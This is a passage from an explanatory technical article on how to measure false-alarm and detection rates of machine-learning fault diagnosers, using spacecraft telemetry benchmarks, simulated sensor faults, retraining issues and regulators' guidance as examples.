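The search shows where a diagnoser goes wrong but not how often it will do so in service. Suppose 80 of 200 runs end in a false report. The false-report rate in service isn't necessarily 40%, because SYSAI is designed to choose difficult conditions. If all 80 lie in a narrow range of conditions that the plant enters for one hour in 10,000, the diagnoser may still be good enough. Engineers need separate data on how often the plant enters that range. The search can also miss a small problem area if none of the first runs falls inside it. If such an area covers 1% of the possible conditions, 50 random runs will miss it 60% of the time. He and Schumann demonstrated the method on simulations with a simple diagnoser and gave no false-alarm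 rates.

Proof can completely cover one part of the diagnoser, the reasoner. Thresholds turn the measurements into yes-or-no signals, so the reasoner has a limited number of patterns to interpret. Twenty signals give about a million patterns, and a computer can check the reasoner's answer to every one. For larger systems, a technique called model checking explores the possible states more efficiently. The proof doesn't cover faults that the thresholds hide, because it starts from the signals and not the measurements.

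### Real anomalies in spacecraft data

Recordings from real spacecraft avoid the artificial faults of a testbed. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) uses 14 years of data from one ESA mission and three and a half from another. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists marked 118 anomalies and 78 "rare nominal events" in Mission 1, and 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events in Mission 2. Rare nominal events include planned manoeuvres, calibrations and resets, but the same reset is an anomaly if nobody commanded it.

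The typical algorithms in the study gave many false detections. When they monitored all the relevant channels, the best precision, or predictive value, was 5% for Mission 1 and 20% for Mission 2. The scoring reduces precision further if an algorithm flags a lot of normal data. But it was lenient about rare nominal events, counting their detection as correct because none of the algorithms could distinguish them from anomalies. An engineer would probably call an alert about a planned manoeuvre a false alarm.

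The algorithm with the best precision for Mission 1 reached 99.9% on a subset of six channels, where it missed more than half of the events, but only 5% on all 58 monitored channels. The two tests contained different events, so they aren't directly comparable, but Kotowski and colleagues explain that monitoring more channels creates more chances for a false detection, which often spreads to unrelated channels.

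Newer methods do much better. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that is retrained every month on the previous month's data, without the engineers' labels. Its precision was 85% for Mission 1 and 72% for Mission 2, but it detected only 41% and 62% of the events. In Mission 2, it also flagged a fifth of the normal data points. Results can depend heavily on the mission. Alcarria and colleagues report that PitIA, the detector's industrial predecessor from 2025, scored 0.42 on Mission 1 and 0.88 on Mission 2, using a combined score that gives precision more weight than detection. The newer detector scored 0.70 on both, although the two systems used different divisions of the data.

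That result may be slightly optimistic, because Alcarria and colleagues chose a different type of model for each mission after analysing the data from the whole mission. A control centre wouldn't have all that data in its second month. They suggest starting with a generic detector and choosing the model later.

Detectors that learn from labelled anomalies can also do well. Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, report 83% precision and 63% detection for a neural network on all the channels of Mission 1. However, the paper lists exactly the same five scores for another network on two different missions. At least one set is probably a copying mistake, which is a reason for caution about the paper's other figures.

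None of these scores measures whether a diagnoser names the right component. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) explains that in ESA's related public challenge, a detection counts as correct if it overlaps in time with a real anomaly on any channel, so a detector could flag the wrong channel and still get full credit. ESA also removed the channel names to protect sensitive information, so no one can check a detection against the physics of the spacecraft, which is probably the kind of check that would help most.

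Real faults are also scarce. In one part of the benchmark for Mission 2, none of the algorithms accurately identified the nine real anomalies among the many rare nominal events. Even if an algorithm had detected all nine, this would show with 95% confidence only that its detection rate was above 72%.

### Simulated faults in attitude sensors

Engineers can simulate as many faults as they want. In *Convolutional neural network design and evaluation*, Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect stuck readings from the accelerometer and gyroscope of Astrone KI, a proposed spacecraft that would fly over the surface of an asteroid like a drone. In their simulations, a sensor froze at its last value or jumped to a random one, on one axis or all three, with or without noise. Ordinary limit checks can miss such faults. A healthy gyroscope can also look stuck during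 a straight flight, so the network compares its readings with the accelerometer's.

The network triggers a recovery action only if it predicts a fault for 27 samples in a row. With this rule, 99% of recovery actions were justified for both sensors. The system triggered a recovery for 95% of accelerometer faults and 85% of gyroscope faults. For the gyroscope, it triggered about 0.6 false recoveries for every 100 recoveries it should have triggered.

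This rate is measured per fault, and the simulated sensors failed far more often than real ones would. Suppose the simulated gyroscope had one fault every 1,000 samples. The simulator produces a sample every 0.1 seconds, so 0.6 false recoveries per 100 faults would mean a false recovery about every five hours. At that rate, nearly all recoveries would be false on a real spacecraft whose gyroscope sticks once a year. The true figure could be much lower if false recoveries tend to happen close to real faults, but the published results don't show whether they do.

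The test flights also came from the same simulation as the training flights. All were straight, about 100 metres long and no more than about 10 metres high. Gallon and colleagues argue that longer and more complex flights would not change what the network learns, but they have not tested this in space. They ran the network on two types of space-qualified computer. This showed that it was fast enough, but did not show that its training faults resembled real ones.

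Gallon and colleagues describe the technology as experimental and accordingly chose a task in which conventional monitoring will eventually detect the consequences of a stuck sensor that the network misses. They therefore prioritized avoiding false recoveries over detecting every fault.

### New conditions and new versions

The 3/T rule assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in service. Suppose only 300 of pump 2's 300,000 clean test hours had hot coolant, but the coolant will be hot 5% of the time in service. Those 300 hours show only that confirmed false reports occur less than once per 100 hours with hot coolant. In service, hot coolant could therefore cause one every 2,000 hours, 50 times as often as the plant allows. Engineers can reduce this risk by setting a minimum number of test hours for each condition they know about, but they can't do this for conditions nobody has thought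 of.

An updated model also has to be tested again, because the clean hours were recorded with the old version. Retraining can correct one mistake and introduce another, even if the code stays the same. The detector built by Alcarria and colleagues went through 161 monthly rounds of training for Mission 1, so its score measures the training procedure rather than any one model. The operator would need more than 400 pumps to collect 300,000 clean hours in the month before the next update.

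Monthly retraining can also hide gradual wear, as weekly updates did in the tank's digital twin. Alcarria and colleagues let the alarm threshold change by at most 5% a month, but 12 increases of 5% would still raise it by 80% in a year.

Replaying stored data is much faster than waiting for new data. If the plant has kept 300,000 hours of recordings from healthy pumps, a computer may be able to run a new version of the diagnoser through them in a few days. Replay works as long as the diagnoser's reports would not have changed what happened to the pumps. It also becomes less reliable each time the engineers reuse the recordings. If they try 20 unrelated versions whose false report rates are all right at the limit of one per 100,000 hours, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The final version therefore needs to be tested on recordings that nobody used to choose it.

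### What regulators accept

Regulators have so far produced more guidance than binding rules for learned systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, provided their models stop learning before they enter service. EASA expects developers to justify their data and training process as well as their test results. In November 2025, it proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a consultation draft, NPA 2025-07.

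The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is a plan rather than a set of requirements, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed during use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. For a fixed model, engineers can at least gather evidence about the version that will fly. The monthly retraining that Alcarria and colleagues propose would be harder to approve, unless each new model counted as a separate version with its own tests.

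For industrial equipment, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends against using AI for fault correction above the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses how AI could be part of a safety function and how conventional protection could supervise it, but sets no requirements. A planned successor that would set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft in 2025.

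The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. It offers principles rather than rules, and considers both how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. By that reasoning, a diagnoser that only suggests inspecting pump 2 would need less evidence than one that can stop the pump by itself.
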